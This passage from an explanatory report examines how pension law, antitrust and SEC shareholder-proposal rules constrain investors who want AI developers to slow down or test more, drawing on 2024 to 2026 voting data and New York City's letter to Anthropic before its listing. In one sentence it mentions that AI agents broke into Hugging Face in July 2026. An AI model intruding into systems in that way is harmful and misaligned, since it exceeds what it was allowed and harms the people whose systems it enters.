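A fund with such an estimate could act on it only within its duties to its savers. A pension trustee is responsible for the whole pool of investments and must consider how each decision affects it, so trustees have more room to think as universal owners than directors bound by the single-firm rule. But the law also limits which benefits trustees may pursue and how investors may work together or put pressure on a company. In late 2026, regulators in the United States and Britain were rewriting parts of this law.

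### American private pensions

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most pension plans run by private American employers, including 401(k) plans, in which employees choose from a menu of funds. Whoever controls a plan's money must act solely in the members' interest, for the exclusive purpose of paying benefits and reasonable expenses. They must also diversify and invest with the care of a prudent expert. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* that "benefits" means financial benefits, such as retirement income.

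This excludes much of what Hart and Zingales mean by shareholder welfare. For the investor with $500,000 in shares, the break-even probability of disaster was one in 30,000 when she counted her own life and one in 300 when she counted only her portfolio. If her money is in a 401(k), the people who run the plan must use the one-in-300 figure.

Since 1988, the Labor Department, which enforces ERISA, has treated voting a plan's shares as part of managing the plan's money. Its detailed rules have changed with the presidency. In 2020, under Donald Trump, it told plans to choose investments solely on "pecuniary factors", according to Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG And Clarify ERISA Duty* (2026). In 2022, under Joe Biden, it dropped that phrase and added that relevant factors may include climate change and other environmental, social and governance (ESG)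 matters. The 2022 rule also let plans use wider benefits to choose between equally good investments, and consider members' preferences when drawing up a menu of funds.

On 24 November 2026 the department published a proposal to reverse most of this. Plans would have to act for the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' financial benefits. The proposal would remove the reference to climate change and the provisions on ties and members' preferences. Plans could still consider ESG factors that they reasonably judge relevant to an investment's risk and return, according to National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*, and the same duties would apply to votes and to meetings with a company's managers. The proposal would also confirm that plans need not vote every share, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026). The public has 60 days to comment,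 and the 2022 rule stays in force until the department adopts a new one.

The proposal would not outlaw the universal-owner argument, because an investor who protects a portfolio from disaster is pursuing financial benefits, but it might make the argument harder to use. The text refers to an investment's risk and return, and a vote that lowers an AI developer's share price is bad for the investment in that developer. A plan would have to persuade a court that the relevant investment was its whole portfolio. The department had already issued strict guidance on votes on 15 April 2026. According to Mondaq's *DOL Issues New Guidance Targeting Retirement Plan Proxy Voting* (2026), plans must use their votes only to maximise risk-adjusted returns, not to promote a legislative, regulatory or public policy cause. A plan that voted to make a developer support AI licensing would therefore need to show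 how licensing would raise the plan's own returns.

*Spence v. American Airlines* gives plans a reason to be careful about how their fund managers vote. Employees sued the airline and its benefits committee because BlackRock, which managed their 401(k) funds, had pursued ESG goals when voting shares. In January 2025 a federal district court in Texas held that the defendants had breached their duty of loyalty by allowing this, but not their duty of prudence, according to Groom Law Group's *Executive Order Directs DOL To Rewrite ERISA Proxy Voting Rules* (2025). In September 2025 the court found that plan members had lost no money but still imposed conditions on how the plan deals with ESG and voting. Groom considers the court's legal positions novel and arguably inconsistent with established law, and other courts need not follow them.

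BlackRock had long said that climate risk is investment risk, but the judge, Reed O'Connor, was not convinced that its policies were about returns. Before voting for restraint at an AI developer, a pension plan would therefore want a written analysis of how restraint would help its portfolio. The ruling also gives employers a reason to avoid managers known for pressing companies on contentious issues, since American Airlines was held responsible for votes that BlackRock cast.

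Companies routinely list climate and governance problems among the material risks in their annual reports, as Sarah Wilson points out in *From Pensions to Power* (2026). Wilson runs a British firm that sells voting research to investors, so she has a commercial interest in the matter. A pension plan may be accused of pursuing non-financial goals if it considers these risks, and of overlooking a risk if it ignores them. Plans that own Anthropic shares are in the same position because the company has warned about existential risk.

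### British trustees

Britain's workplace pension schemes hold more than £2 trillion, and trust law governs most of them. The leading case is *Cowan v. Scargill* (1984). The union had appointed half the trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme, including its own president, Arthur Scargill. Those trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped increasing its overseas investments and kept out of industries that competed with coal. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, ruled against them. He held that when a trust exists to provide financial benefits, the members' best interests are normally their best financial interests, and that trustees must seek the best return in relation to risk.

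The union's trustees argued, much as universal owners do, that members would benefit from a healthier British economy and coal industry. Megarry thought this benefit too speculative and remote, because even such a large scheme could not noticeably affect the national economy. He objected mainly to the evidence, so better evidence might lead to a different result. The same objection would apply to a single pension fund's vote at an AI developer if the founders could outvote all other shareholders.

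Since 1984 the law has come to accept that environmental and social problems can be financial ones. Trustees must now take account of them when they are financially material, according to A&O Shearman's *The Evolution Of Fiduciary Duty For UK Pension Schemes As Institutional Investors* (2026). The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 2014 that trustees may also act on members' ethical concerns if they have good reason to think that members share the concern and if acting on it does not risk significant financial harm to the fund. Trustees could therefore avoid investing in an AI developer that members found objectionable if other investments were about as good financially.

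The law is less clear on what trustees may do about a risk that their own investments help to cause. Solicitors Journal's *Clarifying fiduciary duties in pension investments* separates the effect of system-wide risk on a scheme ("outside-in" risk) from the scheme's contribution to it ("inside-out" risk), and describes the second as harder to reconcile with narrow readings of trustees' duties. A trustee who sells AI shares for fear of a crash is responding to outside-in risk, while one who asks a developer to test its models for longer is addressing inside-out risk.

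In late 2025 the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed an amendment to the Pension Schemes Bill that would have let trustees consider system-level risks, members' views and the foreseeable effects of their investments. The pensions minister, Torsten Bell, promised statutory guidance instead, as IPE reported. The campaign group ShareAction objected that trustees need not follow guidance and that a future government could misuse it, according to mallowstreet's *Statutory guidance set to clarify fiduciary duty*. The bill became law on 29 April 2026. Its most disputed provision was a separate power to make schemes invest up to 10% of their main funds in private markets.

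The government published the draft guidance on 5 November 2026 and will take comments until 28 January 2027. Despite Bell's promise, the guidance will not be statutory, at least at first. Under the draft, a financially material risk can arise in one investment, in the portfolio, in the economy or in the whole system. Conway reports in *Govt launches trustee fiduciary duty guidance consultation* that the examples include technological developments. Trustees can consider risks that are uncertain or hard to quantify. They can also consider how investments might affect members' future living costs, if there is a credible financial connection.

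These points all help a trustee who worries about AI, since the draft would not make trustees wait for a standard estimate of the danger. The provision on living costs still attaches no value to members' lives, but it goes further than American law towards shareholder welfare, since a cyberattack that raised food and power prices would hurt pensioners even if their fund recovered.

The guidance may change what trustees feel able to do more than what they are allowed to do. The Conservative MP Peter Bedford asked what assessment the government had made of the effect on pension pots if trustees accepted lower returns to reduce systemic risk. In his answer of 23 November 2026, in UK Parliament's *Workplace Pensions* (2026), Bell gave no estimate and said the guidance creates no new duties, protections or liabilities. Trustees who accept lower returns from one company would therefore have no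 special defence if a member sued them.

British regulators have so far paid more attention to the risk of a fall in AI shares. The Pensions Regulator published guidance in autumn 2026 on the danger of having too much money in companies that depend on AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Pensions* (2026). A trustee can follow that guidance by moving money elsewhere, which might leave the scheme with fewer votes at the developers.

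### A vote that hurts one holding and helps the rest

Suppose that the shareholders of the AI developer in the earlier example vote on whether to require the safety measure, and that skipping it would add a 1% chance of disaster. A pension fund that owns 1% of every listed company would give up about $1 billion by requiring the measure and avoid an expected loss of $3 billion.

Under American trust law, a vote that reduces risk across a portfolio can generally be prudent even if it lowers one company's earnings. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994, which most states have adopted, has courts judge a trustee's decision about one asset as part of the whole portfolio. Gordon relies on the same idea when he argues that a manager who reduces systematic risk serves savers' financial interests, even if one company earns less.

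Prudence also depends on how trustees reach their decision. The pension fund would lose money if other developers' behaviour cancelled more than two-thirds of the reduction in risk, so its trustees need some evidence of how those developers would respond. Courts usually ask whether trustees investigated properly at the time, not whether they turned out to be right, which helps trustees who act on a danger that may never materialise. Trustees have less reason to pay now for safety in the 2030s if their scheme expects to hand its pensions over to an insurer within a few years, as some British schemes do.

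The duty of loyalty is a harder problem for a manager with many funds. Suppose the firm that votes the pension fund's shares also runs a technology fund, with $10 billion in the developer and $40 billion in other companies. The safety measure would cost the technology fund about $1 billion and save it an expected $0.2 billion, a net loss of $0.8 billion, or 1.6% of its assets. The two funds together would gain $1.2 billion. But the manager owes its duty to each fund separately and cannot justify one fund's loss by another's gain. Tallarita's simulation produced a similar conflict between State Street's funds.

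In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) advised managers with several funds to consider whether one voting policy serves every fund. The manager in the example could vote each fund's shares differently, but each fund owns 1% of the developer, so the votes would cancel out. The manager could also argue that most people in the technology fund own other shares that would benefit. This applies McRitchie's argument against Meta to a fund, and it has the same weakness, because the manager's duty is to the technology fund's investors as investors in that fund. A manager could reduce the problem by announcing its policy before people invest, but that would not be enough for an ERISA plan, whose managers cannot contract out of their duties.

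The technology fund's loss also depends on the developer receiving the profits from speed. If faster automation raised share values across the economy, as it does in the extended example, the broad fund might want to skip the measure too. A manager who voted for restraint would then be acting against the interests of both funds.

Jill Fisch, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that index fund managers are well placed to make such decisions. They compete by charging low fees, so a small team votes at thousands of companies and knows little about most of them. They also vote on behalf of savers who have never told them what they want, and Fisch has proposed that managers find out. Gordon's approach partly avoids the need to know each company, because one policy can cover a whole industry, but it does not help a manager choose between two developers' safety plans.

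### Texas v. BlackRock

Index fund managers own shares in competing AI developers, so any campaign they run to slow AI also raises antitrust questions. In November 2024, Republican-led states headed by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The states allege that the three used their combined holdings in coal companies to reduce output, and that this raised energy prices. The Trump administration's antitrust officials filed a statement supporting the suit.

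Vanguard settled before trial, on 26 February 2026. It agreed to pay $29.5 million and promised not to direct companies' business strategies, threaten to withdraw its investments, nominate directors or submit shareholder proposals, according to Kelley Drye & Warren's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026). It will also offer a choice of voting policies to investors in funds that together hold at least half of the assets in its American share funds.

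BlackRock and State Street continued to fight the case, arguing in the spring that too many other markets and companies stand between their investments and household electricity bills. By 2 November 2026 they had persuaded the judge to narrow it, but claims that Iowa and Nebraska brought for residents who buy electricity survived (Jarvis, 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*).

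If the same managers asked Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic to delay new models, the facts would resemble those alleged about coal. Competitors would be cutting output at the request of common shareholders, and customers might pay more. The managers would reply that they were trying to prevent a disaster. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), when engineers claimed that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that people who restrain competition can't defend themselves by arguing that competition is bad for the public.

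A manager would face less antitrust risk if it asked each developer separately to test its models more thoroughly, because the developers could still compete on price and quality. But a common standard that delayed every release by six months might still look like a cut in output. British trustees get more encouragement to cooperate. The draft guidance suggests that they may work with other investors on systemic risks that one scheme can't manage alone. But if their campaign targeted American developers, they could still face American antitrust claims.

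### Shareholder proposals and meetings with companies

Gordon expected index funds to respond mostly to other shareholders' proposals. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 has long let small shareholders put a proposal on the company's ballot at the company's expense. Under thresholds adopted in 2020, someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years qualifies. Companies can exclude some proposals, including those about ordinary business, and used to ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed with an exclusion.

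On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped giving substantive answers to most requests from companies to exclude shareholder proposals from their ballots, according to Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025). In August 2026 they stopped answering them altogether. A company can therefore decide for itself whether to keep a question about AI safety off its ballot, and the shareholder's main remedy is to sue.

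On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, the federal shareholder proposal rule, saying that it exceeds the agency's powers and intrudes on state law. Shareholders could still raise permitted proposals at meetings, but Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains that they would generally have to send out their own materials to win votes, unless state law or the company's own rules entitled the proposal to a place on the ballot. The company could vote on such a proposal for shareholders who had returned its proxy form, unless they had ticked a box to prevent it. A related proposal would end the notices that investors file to publish their arguments without collecting votes, according to Newsfile (2026).

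These changes matter because, as in the DuPont example, few investors may be willing to pay to put a proposal to a vote, even if most would support it. Index funds that wait for other people's proposals would have fewer to vote on. State law might not make up for this. Texas, where SpaceX is registered, passed a law in 2025 that lets listed companies refuse proposals from anyone with less than $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes.

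Private meetings with companies have also become riskier for investors. An investor with more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report the holding, and one that isn't trying to influence control can use a short form. In February 2025 SEC staff advised that an investor may lose the right to use the short form if it tells directors that its support depends on the company adopting a particular policy, though it can still explain its views. The longer form requires more detail and faster updates, which would be a heavy burden for managers that hold more than 5% of hundreds of companies. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended meetings with companies while they studied the change.

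### Which acts of AI stewardship are open to investors

The table applies these rules to steps an investor might take, as the law stood in early December 2026.

| Step | Legal position | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one developer to publish its safety tests and accidents, or vote for this | Clearly allowed in both countries | The information helps the fund judge its own risk |
| Vote one diversified pension fund's shares for a costly safety measure | Probably allowed in Britain, doubtful in the United States | The fund needs evidence that its whole portfolio gains |
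| Vote all of a manager's funds for the same measure | Doubtful in both | Some funds may lose |
| Tell directors to slow down or lose the manager's votes | Allowed in the United States, but a holder of more than 5% may have to file the longer form; Vanguard's promises limit it further | The SEC staff's 2025 advice treats this as pressure |
| Join other managers in asking rival developers to delay releases | At serious risk of being unlawful in the United States | It resembles the coal case |
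| Accept significantly lower returns for members in order to protect strangers | Barred in both | Trustees must put members' financial benefits first |

Asking for information is the safest step, but it leaves a developer free to ignore its test results. The second step does more, and an American fund could try it at one company with a written financial case. A court would then have to decide whether protecting the rest of a portfolio counts as maximising members' benefits.

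Investors have more freedom to cooperate when they ask governments for safety laws than when they press AI developers directly. Since a 1961 Supreme Court decision involving railway companies, American antitrust law has generally not applied to competitors who jointly lobby for legislation. BlackRock and State Street could therefore campaign together for a law that makes every developer test its models, but they might be sued if they asked the developers to agree on the same delay for testing. They could pay for the campaign themselves, but would have to be careful about using plan members' votes or money for it.

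## How shareholders vote and what they say they want

If the universal-owner argument for restraint is right, managers of broad index funds should back limits on AI developers more often than managers who pick a few shares. If Hart and Zingales are right about shareholder welfare, ordinary savers should back such limits when asked, even at some cost to themselves. None of the votes described here was on whether a developer should slow down, so they test these predictions only indirectly.

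### Fifteen resolutions on AI

Stewart and Meng (2025), of the investment research firm Morningstar, studied 15 resolutions that went to a vote at American companies between December 2023 and February 2025 in *Investor Views on AI Oversight*. Twelve were at Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and one each at Netflix, Warner Bros. Discovery and the restaurant chain Chipotle. Seven asked for reports on harm to people outside the company, such as AI-generated misinformation. Four concerned the board's responsibility for AI, and four asked how the company managed AI risks, including where it got its training data. No resolution asked a company to delay a model or test it for catastrophic dangers.

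At Meta and Alphabet, the founders' votes hide what other shareholders want. Stewart and Meng calculated adjusted support, which leaves out the votes of founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. Adjusted support for the AI resolutions averaged 30%, while support counting every vote averaged about 20%. The 400 environmental and social resolutions of the 2024 voting year averaged 16%. The most popular AI resolution, which asked Meta to report on misinformation, had 54% adjusted support but 17% of all votes.

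Stewart and Meng also looked up how 35 asset managers voted. The 20 American managers backed 30% of the resolutions on average, and the 15 European ones backed 77%. BlackRock supported one, which asked Alphabet for an independent assessment of how its AI-driven advertising affects human rights. Vanguard and State Street supported none.

This is nearly the opposite of what the universal-owner argument predicts. MFS and Fidelity, which are best known for picking shares, each backed more than 70% of the resolutions. Fidelity's own index funds, whose votes a separate firm called Geode casts, backed fewer. Dodge & Cox is an exception, since it also picks shares but supported none. A French index fund and an American one that copy the same index own the same companies, so European managers must vote differently from American ones for reasons other than their portfolios, probably clients, law and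 politics. The Texas suit against BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cannot explain all of the Americans' reluctance, because 11 of the 15 votes took place before the states filed it.

Managers who voted against a resolution usually said the company already did enough or the request was too prescriptive. Stewart and Meng found no manager who dismissed the issue as financially immaterial. Schroders came close, saying it saw no material near-term risk to Chipotle's workforce from automation.

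BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest asset managers, could have changed at least one result. In December 2024, 36% of votes at Microsoft supported a resolution requesting a report on where the company gets its AI training data. The three managers hold roughly a fifth of Microsoft's votes and opposed the resolution, so it would probably have passed with their support. Microsoft could still have ignored the result, because such resolutions are normally requests.

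### Falling support since 2024

In the spring of 2026, AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta received 7.6% of the votes on average, down from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, also counts proposals that are only indirectly related to AI. The six resolutions at these companies on Stewart and Meng's 2024 list averaged about 14%, so support fell less steeply under their narrower definition.

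The table gives results from the three companies' 2026 meetings and Microsoft's December 2025 meeting. The last column removes the founders' votes, assuming they all went against the proposal. These estimates come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which removes all ten-vote shares, and *Meta AGM Results*, by the blogger corpgov.

| Company | Request | Share of votes | Estimate without founders |
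|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta | Report on oversight of AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection review of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Amazon | Report on data centres and climate goals | 18.4% | No estimate |
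| Microsoft | Report on oversight of AI data use | 13.4% | No controlling founder |
| Microsoft | Report on how it prevents customers misusing AI and cloud services | 26.3% | No controlling founder |

Support among outside shareholders fell too. At Alphabet, adjusted support for the misinformation proposal fell from 46% in 2024 to about 29% in 2026, and support for the audit committee proposal fell from 19% to about 12%. Stewart and Meng's method differs slightly from the one used for the 2026 estimates, but probably not by enough to explain such large falls. At Microsoft, where no founder's votes distort the count, the proposal on AI data received barely a third of the support that a similar one had a year earlier.

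Outside shareholders will oppose founders when they care enough about an issue. In the same estimates, 96% of them at Alphabet and 85% at Meta wanted every share to have one vote. They were much less interested in AI. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 504 million votes for the report on AI data and 4.4 billion against. Even without the 3.4 billion votes that corpgov attributes to Zuckerberg, votes against outnumbered votes in favor by about two to one.

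Part of the fall is unrelated to AI. Average support for environmental and social resolutions dropped from 33% in 2021 to 13% in 2025 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Sustainability*, 2026). The number of proposals of all kinds fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026 (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The 2026 Proxy Season*, 2026). Companies also gained more control over their ballots when SEC staff stopped reviewing most exclusions. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four still reached the ballot. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none reached the ballot.

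Glass Lewis reports that a proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council at Amazon got 0.001% of the vote. That figure is weak evidence of what shareholders want, because someone probably raised the proposal at the meeting, after most shareholders had voted. The proposal is not among the four shareholder proposals on the company's ballot, as listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc*.

Proposals that lose sometimes still have an effect. Alphabet set up a risk and compliance committee in October 2025 and cited it when opposing the audit committee proposal. Demands about specific harms also attract more support than demands about AI governance in general. Sister Susan Francois, who co-filed the human rights proposal at Microsoft, says 56% of investors outside management backed a human rights assessment at Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Investor Advocates for Social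 Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), which quotes her, is campaign material for the Microsoft proposal.

Shareholders who file these proposals rarely want less AI. The proposals on data centres asked companies to explain how they would meet their climate commitments despite AI's demand for energy. Andrea Ranger of Trillium Asset Management, quoted in Insurance Journal (2026), wanted a strategy that "preserves both climate goals and leadership in the AI economy". EIN Presswire's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists topics ranging from water use to weapons development, but not the pace of AI development.

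All the 2026 votes in the table took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and investors may now take the danger more seriously. Microsoft's next meeting, on 8 December 2026, will not test this, because its four shareholder proposals concern climate disclosure, human rights, data operations in conflict areas and whether one person should be both chairman and chief executive, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

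### Index funds and carbon emissions

Stewardship also includes private meetings between asset managers and companies. The best evidence that such meetings change what companies do comes from climate change. Azar, Duro, Kadach and Ormazabal (2021), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, found that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street focused their contacts on large companies with high emissions in which they had big stakes. Companies in which the three owned more shares went on to emit less carbon, and this link grew stronger in later years, when the managers were publicly promising to act on environmental problems.

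The study's findings are consistent with universal owners protecting their portfolios, but they cannot establish that these owners caused the emissions cuts. Index managers own more of a company when more of their funds track an index that includes it, and a company that joins a leading index also gets more attention from journalists, regulators and customers. Any of these groups could push it to cut emissions. Some companies may also have sold polluting assets, as Exxon could sell its wells, without reducing the world's emissions.

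Even if the managers did cause the cuts, they may have had other motives. Saving energy can raise a company's own profits, and a green reputation can attract clients. Support for climate resolutions later fell as the politics changed, even though index funds still own the whole market and warming still threatens it. This fits Tallarita's view that client demand and social pressure matter more than portfolio gains.

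Repeating this with AI would be harder, because managers have no measure of a developer's risk that they could ask it to lower each year.

### What savers will pay for

Fund managers' votes may be a poor guide to the views of the people whose money they invest. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets (2021), in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, studied a Dutch pension fund for shop workers that gave its members a real vote. The fund already pressed companies to support three of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as decent work and climate action. Members decided whether it should add a fourth.

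About two-thirds voted in favour, roughly a tenth voted against, and the rest had no opinion. Many supporters expected the change to reduce returns. Members' support was still strong after the fund carried out the decision.

This is the closest real case to the vote that Hart and Zingales recommend, because the result applied to every member and nobody could leave the cost to others. But people who answer a pension fund's survey may care more than those who ignore it. Members also did not choose between stated amounts of pension and stated amounts of social good, so the result does not show how much pension they would give up.

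Experiments that use money can measure how much investors value a company's social impact. In *The Moral Preferences of Investors*, Bonnefon, Landier, Sastry and Thesmar auctioned shares in imaginary companies, some of which gave money to charity and some of which took money from it. Participants bid about 70 cents more for a share when the company gave an extra dollar to charity, and correspondingly less when it took money away.

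In the 2017 version of Hart and Zingales's model, this would mean a weight of roughly 70% on other people's welfare. In that version, an investor would reject the developer's 0.1% risk of disaster only with a weight above 56%, so these participants would have voted for the safety measure. However, they were bidding small sums, and they bid about as much when the charity would get the money whether or not they bought the share. Bonnefon and his co-authors conclude that investors want to own companies that match their values, and found no sign that they were trying to change anything. An investor with this motive could be content with a fund that excludes AI developers, which would do little to make the developers safer.

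In *Do Investors Care about Impact?*, Heeb, Kölbel, Paetzold and Zeisberger (2023) tested whether investors will pay more for a fund that does more good. Experienced private investors chose between an ordinary fund and a sustainable one, which saved half a ton of carbon dioxide for some investors and five tons for others. Both groups would pay a substantial amount for the sustainable fund, but those offered the larger saving would not pay significantly more. Dedicated impact investors, who invest specifically to benefit society, behaved the same way.

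These results seem to conflict with the charity auctions, in which bids rose in line with the donation. The units may explain the difference. Most people know what a dollar is worth to a charity, but few know whether half a ton of carbon dioxide is a lot. When Heeb and his co-authors let investors compare several sustainable funds, the investors paid more for the better ones but responded to how the funds ranked rather than to how much carbon each saved. The chance of an AI disaster is even harder to picture than a ton of carbon dioxide.

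If shareholders' concern for others does not grow with the size of the harm, their votes will depend mainly on what restraint costs them. In the earlier example, an investor with $500,000 in shares gained $233, about 0.05% of her holding, when the developer skipped the safety measure. Suppose every shareholder would give up to $50 for a safer developer, however great the danger. Everyone with less than about $107,000 in shares would then vote for the measure. That includes most American households, but the richest tenth own about 87% of household shares and would mostly vote against it. The measure would therefore lose under one vote per share, even though most people would support it.

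The result reverses if people give up a percentage of their savings instead of a fixed amount. Anyone willing to lose 0.1% would vote for the measure, however rich they were. An experiment that gives everyone the same sum to invest cannot show which assumption is more accurate.

### Letting savers choose how their shares are voted

Some fund managers now let their investors pick a voting policy, as Hart and Zingales proposed. About 40,000 people took part in Vanguard's pilot for the 2024 voting season. Roughly 43% kept Vanguard's own policy, 30% chose to follow each company's board, and 24% chose a policy that gives weight to environmental and social matters. Most of the rest chose not to vote. So more investors wanted to support management than wanted more pressure on companies.

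Only a small fraction of eligible investors took part, and they may not resemble the rest. At BlackRock, clients with roughly a quarter of the eligible money had signed up by 2024. Participation is also low among people who own shares directly. *Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2022) found that American individuals vote only about a third of their shares.

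Voting choice programmes reveal little about investors' views on AI, because each investor picks one ready-made policy that applies to every company. A saver who worries about AI but not about carbon has to accept a policy that mostly covers other issues. Vanguard's settlement with Texas and the other states will extend voting choice to many more of its investors, but it won't help them express a view on AI unless someone writes a policy about it. Pension funds can go further by moving their money. Morningstar reports that some with strong views on sustainability are switching managers, or considering it, to find one whose votes they agree with.

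### A vote that would settle the question

The evidence so far does not support the claim that shareholders would vote for slower AI. Outside shareholders cast most of their votes against requests for reports, even though reports cost a company almost nothing, and support fell between 2024 and 2026. Fund managers would presumably give even less support to a measure that cut a developer's profits. Savers seem more sympathetic than their managers, but the evidence comes from causes other than AI, and nobody told them what benefits they might lose if progress slowed.

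A pension fund could test the claim by repeating the Dutch vote with a question about AI. It would ask a random sample of members whether the fund should vote its shares for a rule requiring AI developers to pass independent safety tests before each release, even if this delayed new models. The fund would promise to follow the result and would tell members what they might lose from the delay, including returns and medical advances.

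Members would see different versions of the question, in which the cost to their pension is 0.05%, 0.5% or 2% and the annual chance of disaster falls by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 percentage point. With 3,600 answers divided evenly, 1,200 people would see each reduction in risk, enough to reliably detect a difference in support of about six percentage points. If support hardly changed between the smallest and largest reductions, members would be expressing a general attitude to AI rather than weighing the danger.

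The description of the disaster should vary too. Some members would read about one that destroyed a fifth of the value of their shares but killed nobody, others about one that killed many strangers but barely affected share prices, and a third group about one that put their own lives at risk. Strong support for restraint in the first group would favour the universal-owner argument, and in either of the others, shareholder welfare. Some members in each group should also be told that foreign developers would continue anyway, since many people might support restraint only if it worked. The fund should count the answers both by person and by size of pension, because the two counts could favour different options.

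A survey of members cannot show what fund managers would do, so shareholders should also vote on the same rule at a company without a controlling founder. Microsoft is the obvious choice. In September 2026 it agreed to keep the existing ownership thresholds for submitting proposals for another year, whatever the SEC decides, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). It might still try to exclude the proposal as ordinary business. If the proposal reached the ballot, investors could compare how broad index funds and technology funds voted. Universal-owner theory predicts more support from the index funds, unless they expect faster automation to raise profits across the economy.

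## Public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds

Public pension funds and sovereign wealth funds fit the theory of universal ownership better than any other investors. They own shares in thousands of companies, expect to exist for generations, and serve people who must live with what those companies do to society. A New York teacher can't move her pension to another city the way a BlackRock client can move their money to another firm. In 2026 several of these funds and their regulators raised concerns about AI. Most were worried about share prices, but New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, also objected to the technology itself.

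### New York City's letter to Anthropic

Levine is an elected official who oversees the city's finances and the pension funds of its teachers, police, firefighters and other workers. In a letter dated 14 October 2026, which became public the next day, he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to delay the company's listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, and Levine wanted him to show the same prudence about selling shares. According to CNA, Levine wrote that the company should instead "focus its energies on addressing these unprecedented risks".

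According to Daily Sabah, the city's pension funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic, out of $330 billion that pays for the retirement of more than 750,000 people. They held it through private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy stakes in unlisted companies. If Anthropic had failed, the pension funds would have lost about $9 per member, whereas a 2% fall in everything they own would cost about $8,800 per member. Levine therefore had much more to fear from damage to the whole economy than from a bad investment in one company.

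The listing would increase the city's stake whether or not he approved. The funds track the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American companies, and Levine's office said they would "automatically become long-term investors" once the index added Anthropic. If the city holds $90 billion of American shares in a market worth $75 trillion, or 0.12% of it, its part of the shares sold to the public would be worth about $130 million at the closing price on the first day of trading. That would rise to about $1.6 billion if every Anthropic share eventually counted towards the index. The initial stake would carry less than one in ten thousand of the votes on general matters, since the founders control most of them.

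Levine wrote when his funds had most to gain from caution. Suppose they own 0.1% of the world share market but only $7 million of a developer worth $1 trillion. They would receive almost none of the profit from skipping a safety measure, so their break-even probability of disaster in the earlier example is about one in 40,000. Once they own the developer in proportion to its size, that probability rises to about one in 300. His office told reporters nothing to suggest that Levine made this calculation, but his request fits the universal-owner argument better than concern about the value of the city's Anthropic shares.

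As comptroller, Levine also has reasons to worry about systemic AI risk that a fund manager lacks. The city promises its workers fixed pensions, so taxpayers, not members, must make up most of any shortfall. An AI disaster that hurt businesses in New York would reduce tax revenue just when the city could have a pension shortfall to cover. Levine had already published a report on what AI might do to the city's economy and finances, according to the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Mark Levine Issues First of Its Kind Report*, and had urged the city to build a recession reserve worth 16% of its tax revenue.

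Anthropic did not immediately reply to reporters. On 16 October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) relayed a post on X saying the company had opened communication with Levine. On the day the letter became public, Anthropic announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access to its systems much like an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

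Levine's letter probably did not cause this arrangement, since Amodei had promised to admit outside evaluators a month earlier and negotiations were under way before Levine wrote. But the arrangement addresses part of his complaint. Pension funds have no staff who could judge a model's safety, and METR's reports may give them something like an audit. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic chose the evaluator, and outside experts have questioned how independent such reviews can be.

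Levine wasn't satisfied, and on 2 November he renewed his warnings about safety and governance, according to Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026), whose headline stressed the weakening of shareholders' rights. According to the same article, Anthropic had told investors it might slow or stop development if it concluded that the risks of continuing exceeded its safeguards, a statement that left the decision with the company.

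The listing went ahead on 19 November. Anthropic sold far more shares than it had first planned, at $83 each, above its target of $70 to $78, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on the first day. Levine's request had concerned money for chips, power and data centres, one of the few things investors could withhold that might have slowed the company. But he could not credibly threaten not to buy, because his funds follow an index that would require them to, and other investors wanted more shares than were on sale.

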